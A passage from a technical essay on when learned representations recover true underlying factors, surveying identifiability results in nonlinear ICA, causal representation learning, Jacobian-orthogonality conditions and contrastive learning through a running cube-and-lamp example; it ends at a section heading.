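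In the three sessions, we assume that the camera stays put, that each photograph determines the scene, and that the cube and the lamp vary independently within a session. We can test these assumptions jointly using the photographs, because at least one is false if no encoder gives coordinates that are independent in all three sessions. A learner can also check whether the spreads differed in enough ways by computing $L$ for its fitted model.

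A good fit, however, does not confirm that the independent quantities are the cube's position and the lamp's brightness. Suppose the operator uses two knobs, one that raises both position and brightness and one that raises position while lowering brightness. If he turns the knobs independently, and varies one more widely in one session and the other more widely in another, the photographs pass every test and the encoder returns the knob settings. These settings are the sum and difference of position and brightness, whereas a visitor to the room would name position and brightness themselves.

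### The order of the frames

A video's frame order is available without labelling, and Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka used it in two methods. Their 2016 method, time-contrastive learning, cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to recognise which segment a sample came from. The segment number is a side variable, like the session, and the method works only if the factors' distributions change over time. Their 2017 method instead relies on each factor's dependence on its own past, and works even if the distributions never change.

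Suppose the cube moves slowly, so its position has a correlation of 0.9 with its position one frame earlier, while the lamp flickers and has a correlation of only 0.5. If both follow standard bell curves, a 45-degree rotation of the two factors cannot be detected from single frames. Earlier frames reveal it, because each rotated coordinate has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous value of the other, whereas the true factors have no such correlation. If both correlations were 0.7, the 0.2 would become zero and the rotation would again be undetectable.

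Liu (2025), in *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows*, proves a general version. A signal is self-sufficient if, once one knows the rest of that signal, the other signals are no help in predicting a missing value. Liu shows that self-sufficiency determines the factors up to order and a separate smooth transformation of each, provided that they depend on their own past and future in sufficiently different ways. The test uses the mixed second derivative

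$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p(s_{i,t} \mid \text{the rest of signal } i)}{\partial s_{i,t}\,\partial s_{i,t'}},$$

which measures how strongly the value at time $t'$ affects the prediction at time $t$. Collected over several times $t'$, these derivatives form a list for each signal. No list may be all zeros, and no two may be proportional. Liu also proves a converse for two Gaussian signals: if they behave alike over time after rescaling, every rotation of them is self-sufficient too.

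This assumption is weaker than the rule of preferring slowly changing coordinates, because it does not favour the cube over the lamp and requires only that they change differently over time. The theorem also assumes that they change independently, which would be false if somebody dimmed the lamp whenever the cube reached the mark. The learner can measure how each recovered signal changes over time and whether one helps to predict the other. As with the sessions, these measurements would not distinguish the cube and the lamp from two independent knobs.

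### Pairs that differ in few factors

Another kind of information comes from pairs of photographs that differ in only one factor, even if nobody records which one. Requiring the encoder's outputs for each pair to differ in exactly one coordinate rules out the scrambling from the 2019 proof, because sliding the cube changes both of the scrambled coordinates.

For two factors, a short argument rules out every other smooth scrambling as well. Suppose sliding the cube from place A to place B changed only the first coordinate, and sliding it from B to C changed only the second. Then the codes for A and C would differ in both coordinates, although only the cube had moved. So one coordinate must follow the cube along the whole groove, and a continuous encoder cannot switch to the other coordinate when the lamp setting changes. The lamp must change the other coordinate, because otherwise the encoder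 would give some different scenes the same code. This argument doesn't require the cube and the lamp to be independent, but it does require pairs from all over their range.

With more factors, several may change at once. In a 2020 paper on weak supervision, Locatello and colleagues proved that knowing how many factors changed, without knowing which, can be enough to recover the factors if the set of changed factors varies enough among the pairs. Two factors that always changed together would remain mixed. Shu and colleagues, also in 2020, distinguished two guarantees that such supervision can give. One is that a learned coordinate stays the same while its factor does, and the other is that changing the coordinate alters only its factor.

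An experimenter can make such pairs deliberately, or take neighbouring video frames and assume that little changes in a fraction of a second. (Engineers also use pairs to mark changes that an encoder should ignore, but here the encoder has to represent every change.) The data can refute the assumption by showing that no encoder changes only one coordinate per pair. But if somebody turned one console knob between the photographs in each pair, an encoder whose coordinates followed the knobs would meet that condition.

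### Interventions

If an automatic dimmer responds to the cube's position, the two factors are no longer independent. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover factors that influence one another and a graph of which influences which. Many of its theorems use *interventions*, which are outside changes such as clamping the cube in place.

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, study linear mixing, $x = Bz$, where each factor is a weighted sum of the factors that influence it plus its own noise. The data come from several environments. One has no interventions, and in each of the others some of the factors are held fixed. Suppose a set of sensors responds linearly to the cube and the lamp. When the cube is held fixed, the readings vary only along the lamp's column of $B$, and when the lamp is held fixed, they vary only along the cube's column. These two environments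 therefore reveal both columns up to scale.

When there are many factors, clamping several at once saves effort. To find the column for one factor, Lee and colleagues take the environments that leave it free and look for the one direction of variation they share. This works if, for any two factors, each is clamped in some environment that leaves the other free. Four environments with clamping can meet that condition for six factors, by clamping each factor in a different pair of the four, and ten can meet it for 252. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, whereas clamping one factor at a time requires a number proportional to it. Nobody needs to record which factors were clamped, because this can be worked out from the number of directions in which the readings vary. To recover the graph as well, Lee and colleagues need data at two noise levels,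 with a different ratio between the levels for each factor.

Recovering the factors requires more information when the mixing is nonlinear. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) trains an encoder to retain enough information to rebuild every image, and to keep one coordinate constant across images taken while one factor was held fixed. The main analysis covers polynomial mixing. An extension beyond polynomials fixes each factor at several values and assumes that this doesn't change the range of the other factors.

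Interventions require someone or something that can act on the scene, such as an experimenter or the robot arm. Biologists intervene in a similar way when they edit several genes at once. The linear theorem assumes that a clamp holds its factors completely still and doesn't affect the sensors. Researchers have since tried causal methods on a physical apparatus where such conditions hold only roughly. An observer can see from the data that the number of directions of variation has dropped, but can't tell whether the clamp was on the cube or on one of the console's knobs.

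### A common condition

These proofs have a similar structure, which two frameworks from 2026 make explicit. Both use *transitions*, which are maps from one model's factors to another's, such as the scrambling map in the 2019 proof. According to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026), a transition can produce a rival model only if the assumptions permit both the new distribution of factors and the new mixing function. If every transition that meets both conditions only reorders or rescales the factors, the factors are identifiable up to order and scale. The scrambling map meets both conditions when one assumes only independent factors and a smooth mixing function, but with the three sessions it fails the condition on distributions.

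*Concept Modulation Models* extends this to data with side variables, interventions or other recorded conditions. Its central quantity is the log-ratio between the factor distribution under one condition and the distribution under a reference condition. Two models fit the data equally well only if a transition between them preserves all the observed log-ratios. Each family of models still needs its own argument about which transitions remain, so the framework organises the earlier proofs without replacing them. The framework also covers prediction, since two models that agree on three conditions will agree on a fourth exactly when their transition also preserves the fourth log-ratio. The paper describes two other unifying efforts from 2025. Yao and colleagues start from quantities that stay invariant across datasets, and Reizinger and colleagues start from exchangeable mechanisms.

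### How much data the guarantees need

The identifiability theorems assume that the learner has the exact distribution of the data. Khemakhem and colleagues show how training can go wrong when it doesn't. They made artificial data in which the average of one observed variable differed so much between segments that this average alone was enough to tell the segments apart. The time-contrastive network then classified the segments well without separating the signals.

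Lyu and Fu gave the first bound for learning from side variables with a finite number of samples $N$. They write the true factors as functions $v_i(y)$ of the learned coordinates $y$, and let $\gamma_{jk}$ list the mixed second derivatives $\partial^2 v_i/\partial y_j \partial y_k$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\gamma_{jk}\rVert^2 \le O\!\left(\frac{D\,C_t(1+e^{\alpha})}{e^{\alpha/2}\sigma_*^2}\Big(\mathfrak{R}_N + \nu + \alpha\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\Big)^{1/2}\right).$$

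Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures the flexibility of the network and shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, while $\nu$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data because the network cannot represent the ideal answer. The constant $\alpha$ limits the size of the network's output, $C_t$ limits a fourth derivative, and $\sigma_*$ is larger when different values of the side variable have more distinct effects on the factors. The bound requires independent samples, an invertible encoder and training that finds the best solution. When $\nu$ is zero, halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. Otherwise, the bound does not shrink to zero however much data is added.

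$\gamma_{jk}$ can be small even when the factors are not separated, because the mixed derivatives are zero when the learned coordinates are the sum and difference of the true ones. The linear equations behind the proof also contain products of first derivatives, which would reveal that case. In a test with two factors and five time segments, Lyu and Fu found that recovery improved as they widened the network to 64 units per layer and then declined, as one would expect if added flexibility eventually harms recovery more than it helps.

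For interventions with linear mixing, Lee and colleagues obtain a faster rate. With $p$ sensors, $d$ factors and $n$ samples in total, their estimate $\hat B$ satisfies

$$\inf_{D_d}\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\lVert \hat B - B D_d\rVert_F \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{r\log(pn)}{n}}$$

with probability above $1 - 1/(pn)$, where $D_d$ allows for the unknown scale of each factor and $r$ is the largest number of factors left free in any environment. Four times the data roughly halves this error. The result assumes noiseless sensors, light-tailed data, similar sample sizes in all environments, factors whose variation is neither vanishing nor unlimited in any direction, and columns of $B$ that are not too nearly dependent. An earlier bound by Acartürk and colleagues, for interventions on one factor at a time, shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$.

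When the mixing is nonlinear, estimation error can make the recovered factors much less accurate. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) reports a simulation with eight factors and two interventions on each, using a method that relies on the gradient of the data's log-density. The recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true ones when the gradients were exact, but only 0.64 when a network estimated the gradients from 30,000 samples.

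Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gives a much simpler formula for learning from side variables,

$$n = \Theta\!\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\,\Delta}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is one minus the average correlation with the true factors and $\Delta$ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference, between the factor distributions for two values of the side variable. Besides regularity conditions on the mixing, the network and the training loss, the formula requires only that $\Delta$ be positive. That cannot be enough. $\Delta$ is positive when sessions differ only in their averages, yet Khemakhem and colleagues proved that no amount of data removes the rotation in that case. Jiang's proof infers from a positive $\Delta$ that the training loss rises in every direction away from the true solution, but there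 it is flat along the rotation. In Jiang's own simulations the error should have fallen as $n^{-0.5}$. The best configuration achieved $n^{-0.0014}$, at which doubling the data removes about a tenth of one percent of the error.

More measurements of each scene can replace some of the missing assumptions. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) considers $p$ yes-or-no measurements, each of which depends through a known curve on a weighted sum of the latents. If the distribution of the latents is unrestricted, the data almost never determine the weights exactly. But as $p$ grows, the ambiguity shrinks faster than any power of $1/p$, at the rate $\exp\{-c(\log p)^2\}$ for some positive constant $c$. This measure of ambiguity ignores rotations, so even a very large number of measurements does not determine which axes to use.

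### What selects the axes

Under each of these theorems, if the factors vary in a certain way, any model that exactly matches the data distribution recovers them, up to the stated ambiguity. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that their training method finds such a model, but the proof assumes unlimited data, a network family that contains the right answer and perfect optimization.

The condition also determines which factors the theorem recovers. Suppose a set of photographs covers a wide range of cube positions and lamp settings in every combination. If someone pairs them so that either the cube's position or the lamp's brightness changes, an encoder that must change one coordinate per pair will recover position and brightness. If he pairs the same photographs so that either the sum or the difference of position and brightness changes, it will recover the sum and the difference. The images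 are identical both times, so the pairing alone selects the axes. That selection reflects how things in the room happened to move if the pairs are neighbouring frames of a video, or what a person chose to hold fixed if he assembled the pairs himself.

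## Theorems that recover the factors by restricting how images are formed

In the 2019 proof, the rival account of the photographs uses a strange mixing function that unscrambles two numbers before forming a picture from them. If theorists assume that no such function produced the images, unordered and unlabelled photographs may be enough to determine the factors. Because this assumption is about how a scene becomes an image, nobody has to record sessions, pair photographs or clamp the cube.

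Most of these assumptions concern the *Jacobian* $J$ of the mixing function, a matrix with a row for each pixel value and a column for each factor. Column $i$ lists how fast every pixel changes when factor $i$ rises and the others stay fixed, so it gives the direction in which that factor moves the image. For the cube and the lamp, suppose that pixel $k$ has the value $b\,r_k(p)$, where $b$ is the lamp's brightness and $r_k(p)$ is the share of light reflected by whatever that pixel sees when the cube is at $p$. The two columns are

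$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial b} = r(p), \qquad \frac{\partial x}{\partial p} = b\,r'(p),$$

and their inner product is

$$\frac b2\,\frac{d}{dp}\sum_k r_k(p)^2.$$

If the table is plain and the cube looks the same wherever it stands, the sum stays constant as the cube slides. The inner product is then zero, so the two directions are at right angles. When the cube covers the painted mark, the sum changes and the angle differs slightly from 90 degrees.

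### Equal steps in every direction

The strictest of these assumptions is *local isometry*, $J^TJ = I$, which means that a small step in the factors changes the image by an amount equal to the size of the step, whichever factors it involves. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, proved that this is enough to recover the factors, up to order and a separate transformation of each, if they are also sufficiently non-Gaussian and their range is connected. The result also holds if the map becomes isometric only after each factor is separately rescaled and the rescaled factors are linearly mixed.

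The method first finds each image's nearest neighbours by pixel distance, fits a flat patch to each neighbourhood, and joins the patches into one set of coordinates. With unlimited data, isometry guarantees that the coordinates are a linear mixture of the rescaled factors. Linear ICA then separates the mixture. On 3,000 images of a white square at random places on a black background, the method recovered the square's horizontal and vertical positions.

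Horan and colleagues also made eight sets of realistic pictures by varying two internal settings of StyleGAN2, a network that generates images. Their method separated the factors in all eight sets. For pictures of a cat that varied in pose and fur colour, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true settings, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders they tried. The true settings were principal components of the generator's internal space, so the tests provide little evidence about factors that a person might have listed beforehand.

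The cube and the lamp do not satisfy the assumption. Sliding the cube changes the image by an amount proportional to $b$, and no rescaling of $p$ alone can correct that. In the simple model above, with a cube that looks the same everywhere, distances between similar photographs match those between points on a flat sheet, where $b$ is the distance from a centre and $p$ is proportional to the angle around it. The isometric coordinates of that sheet are

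$$b\cos(cp) \quad\text{and}\quad b\sin(cp)$$

for some constant $c$. The first stage would return a linear mixture of these. Each of them generally changes when the lamp does and when the cube does, and linear ICA cannot separate the two.

### Right angles without equal steps

A weaker assumption keeps the right angles and lets the step sizes vary. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* motivates it with people talking at a party. Where one speaker stands should not be fine-tuned to where another stands or to the placement of the microphones, so their contributions to the recordings should be unrelated. The paper expresses this by requiring the columns $J_i$ of the Jacobian to be orthogonal. A measure of how far a mixing function departs from the requirement is

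$$C = \sum_i \log\lVert J_i\rVert - \tfrac12\log\det(J^TJ).$$

The columns span a slanted box. The first term is the logarithm of the volume the box would have if its sides were at right angles, and the second is the logarithm of its actual volume. $C$ is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the columns are orthogonal. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to data with more measurements than factors, such as images.

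Both standard kinds of false solution tend to fail this test. In Darmois's construction, the first reading depends only on $z_1$, so with two readings the columns of the Jacobian have the form $(a, c)$ and $(0, d)$. Their inner product is $cd$, and $d$ cannot be zero, so the columns are orthogonal only if $c$ is zero, in which case each reading depends on just one component.

The scrambling in the 2019 proof fails instead because changing its two coordinates does not always move the image in perpendicular directions. Suppose position and brightness, each measured as a fraction of its range, move the image equally far and at right angles. With the cube at 84 centimetres and the lamp at 50 percent, changing the two scrambled coordinates moves the image in directions about 62 degrees apart. These directions are perpendicular when both factors are at the middle of their range, but not in most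 other scenes.

These arguments rule out particular alternative solutions. Nguyen and Fu (2025) point out in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* that independent mechanism analysis had only a local guarantee, so a quite different mixing function might fit equally well.

### The ball on a field

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, offer a global guarantee, and one of their two theorems does not require the factors to be independent. They start from the same orthogonality condition,

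$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}^{\!\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad\text{for all } i \neq j,$$

where $f$ is the mixing function, and they use a ball on a field to show why it is not enough by itself. One can describe the ball's position by Cartesian coordinates, its distances along the length and the width of the field. One can also use polar coordinates, its distance from a fixed point and its angle around that point. Increasing the distance moves the ball directly away from the point, and increasing the angle moves it sideways. The two polar directions are at right angles everywhere, just as the Cartesian ones are.

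If the ball's two Cartesian coordinates were independent, that could be enough to identify them as the factors, as it is when the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field. Simon and colleagues want a condition that also works for dependent factors, so they require only that every combination of factor values can occur. Formally, the set of possible values must be a hypercube after a separate monotone rescaling of each factor.

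On a field 100 metres long and 60 metres wide, a ball can be at any position along the length whatever its position across the width. Its distance from a corner, however, can limit its angle, measured from the long side. At 50 metres the ball can be at any angle from 0 to 90 degrees, but at 110 metres only angles between about 25 and 33 degrees are still on the field. The condition therefore selects Cartesian coordinates over polar ones.

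The condition also selects between two descriptions of the table. The directions are orthogonal both for the pair $b$, $p$ and for the pair $b\cos(cp)$, $b\sin(cp)$. Only $b$ and $p$ can take every combination of values, provided that the lamp never goes completely dark, which would hide the cube's position. The condition still holds if someone tends to turn up the lamp when the cube is at the far end, but it fails if an automatic dimmer sets a fixed brightness for each position.

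The coordinates that the condition selects depend on where the ball can go. If the ball stays on the bend of a running track, every distance from the centre of the bend can occur with every angle, but many combinations of length and width are off the track. The same condition then selects polar coordinates.

### The theorem and its extra condition

Simon and colleagues prove that the images determine the factors, up to order and a separate rescaling of each, if orthogonality, the all-combinations condition, one further condition and some smoothness requirements hold. Another version of the theorem replaces the all-combinations condition with the requirement that the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, as in linear ICA.

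The proof compares two models that fit the same images. For every scene, each model gives a set of perpendicular directions for the same small patch of possible images, so a rotation or reflection $R$ turns one set into the other. The aim is to show that $R$ only reorders or reverses the directions.

1. Rescale the factors of both models so that each set of possible values fills a unit cube. The map from one cube to the other takes faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
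2. Along an edge, the two sets of directions must coincide, except for their order and signs. $R$ is therefore constant there.
3. At a corner, an edge runs along every coordinate. Changing any one factor by itself leaves $R$ unchanged, so all its derivatives with respect to single factors are zero.
4. The further condition then makes the mixed derivatives zero too. Because the functions are analytic, which means that their derivatives at one point determine them nearby, $R$ is constant throughout the cube.

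The axes thus come from the limits of what can occur, much as the sides of the parallelogram reveal them in linear ICA. The fourth step depends on a requirement that Simon and colleagues call having no purely joint variation:

$$\partial_i^k R(u) = 0 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and } k\geq 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \partial^\alpha R(u)=0 \ \text{ for all } |\alpha| \geq 1.$$

In words, if $R$ does not change at all when factors vary one at a time, it must not change when several vary together.

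This is more than a technicality. Take a square field with length $x$ and width $y$ both running from 0 to 1, and describe the ball by

$$u = x + 0.1\,\sin(\pi x)\cos(\pi y).$$

We can define $v$ by numbering the curves that cross the curves of constant $u$ at right angles. The directions for $u$ and $v$ are then perpendicular everywhere, and every combination of the two occurs exactly once on the field. Yet $u$ depends on both $x$ and $y$. If the ball rolls straight across the middle of the field, $x$ stays at 0.5 while $u$ falls from 0.6 to 0.4. So orthogonality and the all-combinations condition do not determine the factors by themselves, and only the condition on joint variation excludes these bent coordinates.

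Simon and colleagues defend that condition on principle, arguing that if an effect appeared only when several factors changed together, it would be "a mechanism with no owner", and the factors would not be separate mechanisms. They interpret it as a condition on each model individually, in which case the straight coordinates satisfy it and the bent ones don't. As formally stated, however, the condition compares two models. It prevents a class of models from containing both kinds of coordinates, but it doesn't determine which should stay.

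### Tests on artificial data

To test the theorem, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that assign an exact probability to each data point. They drew three, six or nine factors, sometimes independent and sometimes not, and mixed them with functions built to have orthogonal Jacobians. They trained half of the networks with the penalty $C$ and half without it. Both groups fitted the data well, but those trained without the penalty did not recover the factors. For six independent factors, the average rank correlation with the true values was 0.96 with the penalty and 0.71 without. Recovery was about as good for dependent factors as for independent ones.

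Some runs failed even with the penalty. The learned range of the factors could fold over on itself, which fits the data fairly well but violates the all-combinations condition. This happened more often with nine factors. An extra penalty at the edge of the range helped, but it required knowing something about the range in advance. The training also computed the full Jacobian at every step, which takes too much computation for images.

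These experiments support the theorem where its assumptions hold by design. They do not show whether photographs satisfy them. (Simon and colleagues also use orthogonality to explain why variational autoencoders sometimes separate factors, and tested that on simple images.)

### Whether this overturns the 2019 result

Simon and colleagues' independent-factor theorem is compatible with the 2019 theorem of Locatello and colleagues, although Simon and colleagues write that it "directly challenges the widely accepted impossibility result". Locatello and colleagues allow arbitrary mixing functions and conclude that no method can succeed on all of them without an inductive bias. Simon and colleagues exclude most mixing functions, including those that produce the rival accounts. Linear ICA, which also works without labels, is compatible with the 2019 theorem for the same reason. Simon and colleagues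 describe their assumption as moving the inductive bias from the factors' statistics to the factors' effects on the image.

Their theorem counts against a looser claim that people sometimes draw from the 2019 result, that separating factors always requires labels or other side information. It also shows that the factors don't have to be independent.

They also argue, more ambitiously, that unsupervised disentanglement makes sense only if concepts have a definition that does not depend on people, and that statistical independence is the wrong definition. Hair length and gender are correlated but are clearly different concepts. So are altitude and temperature, since one can heat a room on a mountain without changing its altitude. In their view, two concepts are separate when each has its own effect on what we observe and one can adjust each without the other. If this orthogonality defines concepts,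 the scrambled coordinates do not qualify as a rival set.

This definition has a real advantage over the side-variable theorems, which cannot distinguish the cube and the lamp from the console whose two knobs each change both. If the cube and the lamp move the image at right angles, the knobs move it along the sum and the difference of those two directions, and the inner product of the knobs' directions is

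$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial x}{\partial p}\right\rVert^2 - \left\lVert\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right\rVert^2,$$

which is zero only where the two effects are equally strong. Orthogonality therefore favours the cube and the lamp, as most visitors to the room would.

But the assumption can fail for factors that people consider distinct, such as the cube's position and the lamp's brightness. If the lamp stood at one end of the groove, sliding the cube towards it would brighten the cube, and so would turning up the lamp, so the two directions would no longer be at right angles. Simon and colleagues call the assumption a "structural design criterion" for the representation one wants to learn, rather than an empirical property to check in a given dataset, which would mean that someone has to choose it.

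### How pixel weights change the angles

Whether two directions are at right angles also depends on how much weight each pixel value gets. Suppose an image has only two values, red and blue. One factor raises both equally, so its direction is $(1, 1)$. Another raises red and lowers blue by the same amount, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Their inner product is $1 - 1 = 0$, so they are at right angles when the two values have equal weight.

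Doubling the blue channel changes the directions to $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. Their inner product is now $1 - 4 = -3$, and the angle between them has grown from 90 degrees to about 127. The scene, its factors and the information in the image are unchanged, but the factors no longer satisfy the definition of concepts. Cameras routinely rescale colour channels in this way to correct for the colour of the light. Weighting pixels near the centre more heavily would have a similar effect on the cube and the lamp, because the weighted sum of squares would then change as the cube slid past the centre.

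It might be reasonable to choose a weighting based on the values the sensor records or on the differences that human eyes can detect, but neither weighting comes from the images, and the two may not agree.

*Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) makes the choice of inner product explicit. Its method takes two inputs, the probability density of the data and a *metric* $G$, a matrix that defines the inner product of two directions $u$ and $v$ as $u^TGv$ and can vary from image to image. When the blue channel is doubled, giving blue a weight of one quarter in the metric makes the inner product $1 - 4/4 = 0$ and restores the right angle.

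Given a metric, the method looks for axes around one image at a time, without assuming a single set of factors for the whole dataset. It takes the second derivatives of the log-density, corrects them for the curvature of the space, and chooses axes along which the mixed derivatives are zero. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for the factors to be independent near that image. In tests where the sources, density and metric were known, the method recovered the sources on several curved surfaces, while the success of ordinary ICA methods depended on the coordinates used to record the data.

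For real data, someone has to supply the metric. Cunningham suggests deriving it from an already trained encoder, measuring a change in the image by how far it moves the encoding. This is sensible for interpreting the encoder, but the resulting axes cannot serve as a neutral standard for judging it.

### Which pixels a factor changes

A condition that depends only on which pixels change, not by how much, is unaffected by reweighting. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) study several such conditions in *Mechanistic Independence*. In the simplest, no pixel responds to more than one factor, as with two objects that never overlap or cast shadows on each other. If a learner's coordinates also affect separate sets of pixels, each coordinate must follow one object. If one coordinate followed the sum of the two objects' positions and another followed the difference, each would change the pixels of both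 objects.

A factor can be a whole object with several properties, as long as it does not split into parts that affect separate pixels. The theorem then recovers each object as a block of coordinates, without determining the axes inside the block. It would separate a mug from the cube, but not the mug's position from its orientation. The theorem allows the factors to be statistically dependent.

Matthes and colleagues also allow factors to affect some of the same pixels, which covers some shadows, reflections and partly hidden objects. Each factor must still affect at least one pixel that the other does not, and the theorem adds conditions on how sparse the learned influences are. The cube and the lamp fail even this weaker requirement, because the lamp changes every pixel that the cube changes. They also violate a related assumption, that the image is a sum of separate contributions from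 each object, because sliding the cube the same distance changes the image more under a bright lamp.

Conditions of this kind also depend on how an image is recorded. Doubling a channel leaves a zero at zero, but replacing red and blue with their sum and difference can make separate effects overlap. By contrast, any rotation of the pixel values preserves orthogonality, but unequal rescaling can break it. Matthes and colleagues write that there is no universal notion of mechanistic independence comparable to statistical independence, and offer a family of criteria instead.

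### Diverse influence and ordering by entropy

Nguyen and Fu argue that exact orthogonality is often hard to justify and that sparsity does not always hold, so they assume only that the factors influence the measurements in sufficiently different ways. Each row of the Jacobian lists how strongly every factor influences one pixel. The rows must be spread widely enough to surround the origin and nearly fill a diamond-shaped region, whose proportions can differ from scene to scene. Roughly, each factor must dominate at least two pixels, brightening one and darkening the other. This requires at least twice as many pixels as factors, a condition images easily meet.

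Their training rule makes $\det(J^TJ)$ as large as possible while limiting the total influence on each pixel and requiring the network to rebuild every image. They prove that if the diversity condition holds everywhere, the best solution recovers the factors up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each one.

In one test, they used random neural networks to mix five factors into 60 measurements, after adjusting half of the outputs so that a single factor dominated each. The recovered factors explained 87 percent of the variance in the true factors, compared with 53 percent for the orthogonality penalty and 60 percent for a sparsity penalty. With three factors, the variance explained fell from 90 percent to 55 percent as the number of measurements dropped from 40 to three. The comparison favours their method because the data came from a process designed to suit it.

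The theorem would not apply to the table, because turning up the lamp brightens some pixels and leaves others unchanged but darkens none. The lamp therefore has no pixels of the second kind.

Galperin and Köthe (2026) return to orthogonality in *From Core to Detail* and apply it to photographs. They state that unsupervised disentanglement needs an inductive bias. They suspect that models with exactly orthogonal directions and independent latents cannot fit every dataset, so they add $C$ to the training objective as a penalty with an adjustable strength. To reduce computation, they estimate $C$ from one randomly chosen column of the Jacobian at a time.

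Galperin and Köthe trained flows on photographs of celebrities' faces, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, and counted how many features reappeared when they repeated the training with a different random start. With the penalty at strength 1, 121 of the 2,352 features reappeared, and about 154 did with longer training. At strength 0.1, the number fell to 25. Tuned variational autoencoders reproduced at most 16 features, and flows without the penalty reproduced none. These results are evidence of statistical identifiability, in Nelson and colleagues' sense. Galperin and Köthe do not aim for structural identifiability, because nobody knows the true factors behind photographs of faces.

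They also shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way and trained again. After undoing the shuffle, they found matching features, including ones for eyeglasses and gaze direction. This agrees with the mathematics, since shuffling is a kind of rotation and leaves $C$ unchanged, whereas doubling a colour channel would change it.

After training, Galperin and Köthe rank the features by entropy, which here is a constant plus the average of $\log\lVert J_i\rVert$. Features that change the pixel values more therefore rank higher. Head pose, which alters the whole picture, ranks above gaze direction, which alters only a few pixels around the eyes. But someone who wanted to know whether the person was looking at the camera would need gaze direction.

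## Theorems on what paired and predictive training makes an encoder ignore

Engineers often train an encoder on pairs of images that they declare equivalent, so that the size of a pixel change doesn't decide what the encoder registers. Training pushes the encoder to give both images in a pair nearly the same encoding. The encoder therefore has to ignore the difference between the two images, whereas it had to register the difference between paired photographs when the pairs were used to recover the cube and the lamp.

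### How training on pairs works

The pairs usually come from software. A program takes a photograph and makes two altered copies, or *views*, by cropping at random, shifting the colours or changing the brightness. Engineers call such an alteration an *augmentation*. An encoder that gave every image the same output would agree perfectly on all pairs. This failure is known as *collapse*, and to prevent it the training rule must also reward differences between photographs. In *contrastive learning*, the program compares the encoding $q$ of one view with the encoding $k^+$ of its partner and with the encodings $k^-$ of views of other photographs. A common choice is to minimise

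$$-\log\frac{\exp(q\cdot k^+/\tau)}{\exp(q\cdot k^+/\tau)+\sum_{k^-}\exp(q\cdot k^-/\tau)}.$$

Each product measures how similar two encodings are, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low when $q$ is much more similar to its partner than to the other encodings.

Suppose one of the augmentations multiplies every pixel value in a view by the same random number. In the simple model of the table, where each pixel value is proportional to the lamp's brightness, turning the dimmer has the same effect. The lamp's setting then doesn't help the encoder find a view's partner, because the two views appear to show different settings. Including this augmentation therefore trains the encoder to ignore the lamp's setting, even if the engineer added it out of habit and didn't intend that effect.

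### Content and style

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021). They divide the factors into *content* $c$, which is the same in both views, and *style* $s$, which can differ. The two views are $x = f(c, s)$ and $\tilde x = f(c, \tilde s)$, where the mixing function $f$ is smooth and invertible. A pair need not change every style factor, but each style factor must change in some pairs and must be able to move from any value to any nearby one. Style may depend on content, so the theorem still holds if an automatic dimmer responds to the cube, as long as the lamp also varies within pairs.

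The encoder $g$ has as many outputs as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(g(x)),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when they spread evenly over their range. Contrastive learning approximates this rule when it compares each view with many other photographs. With unlimited data, any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum satisfies $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. Its output contains all the information about content and none about style.

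The proof is easy to follow when the cube's position is the only content and the lamp's brightness is the only style.

1. A perfect score is possible. An encoder could output the rank of the cube's position among all the images. Both views in a pair would get the same number, and ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, so this encoder minimises both terms at once. With several content factors, Darmois's construction supplies suitable ranks.
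2. Every optimal encoder must therefore agree on essentially all pairs. If its output changed with the lamp in some scene, it would disagree on pairs that show nearby scenes with slightly different lamp settings, and such pairs do occur.
3. The output must also distinguish all positions of the cube. If it rose as the cube slid along the groove and then fell again, a smooth curve would be flat at the turning point. Outputs would pile up there instead of spreading evenly.

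If an engineer instead kept the lamp fixed within each pair and moved the cube, the same rule applied to the same photographs would produce an encoder that records the lamp and discards the cube. The designer therefore decides what counts as style by choosing what varies within the pairs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of augmentations implicitly defines the division into content and style. They also trained encoders on computer-generated pictures of objects with known positions, rotations and colours, and found that the encoders discarded different factors depending on the augmentation. Colour distortion, for example, removed most of the information about hue.

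Unlike the 2019 theorem, this one concerns what the encoder discards. It does not determine the axes of the content, because $h$ can mix several content factors in any invertible way.

### Augmentations that help one task and hurt another

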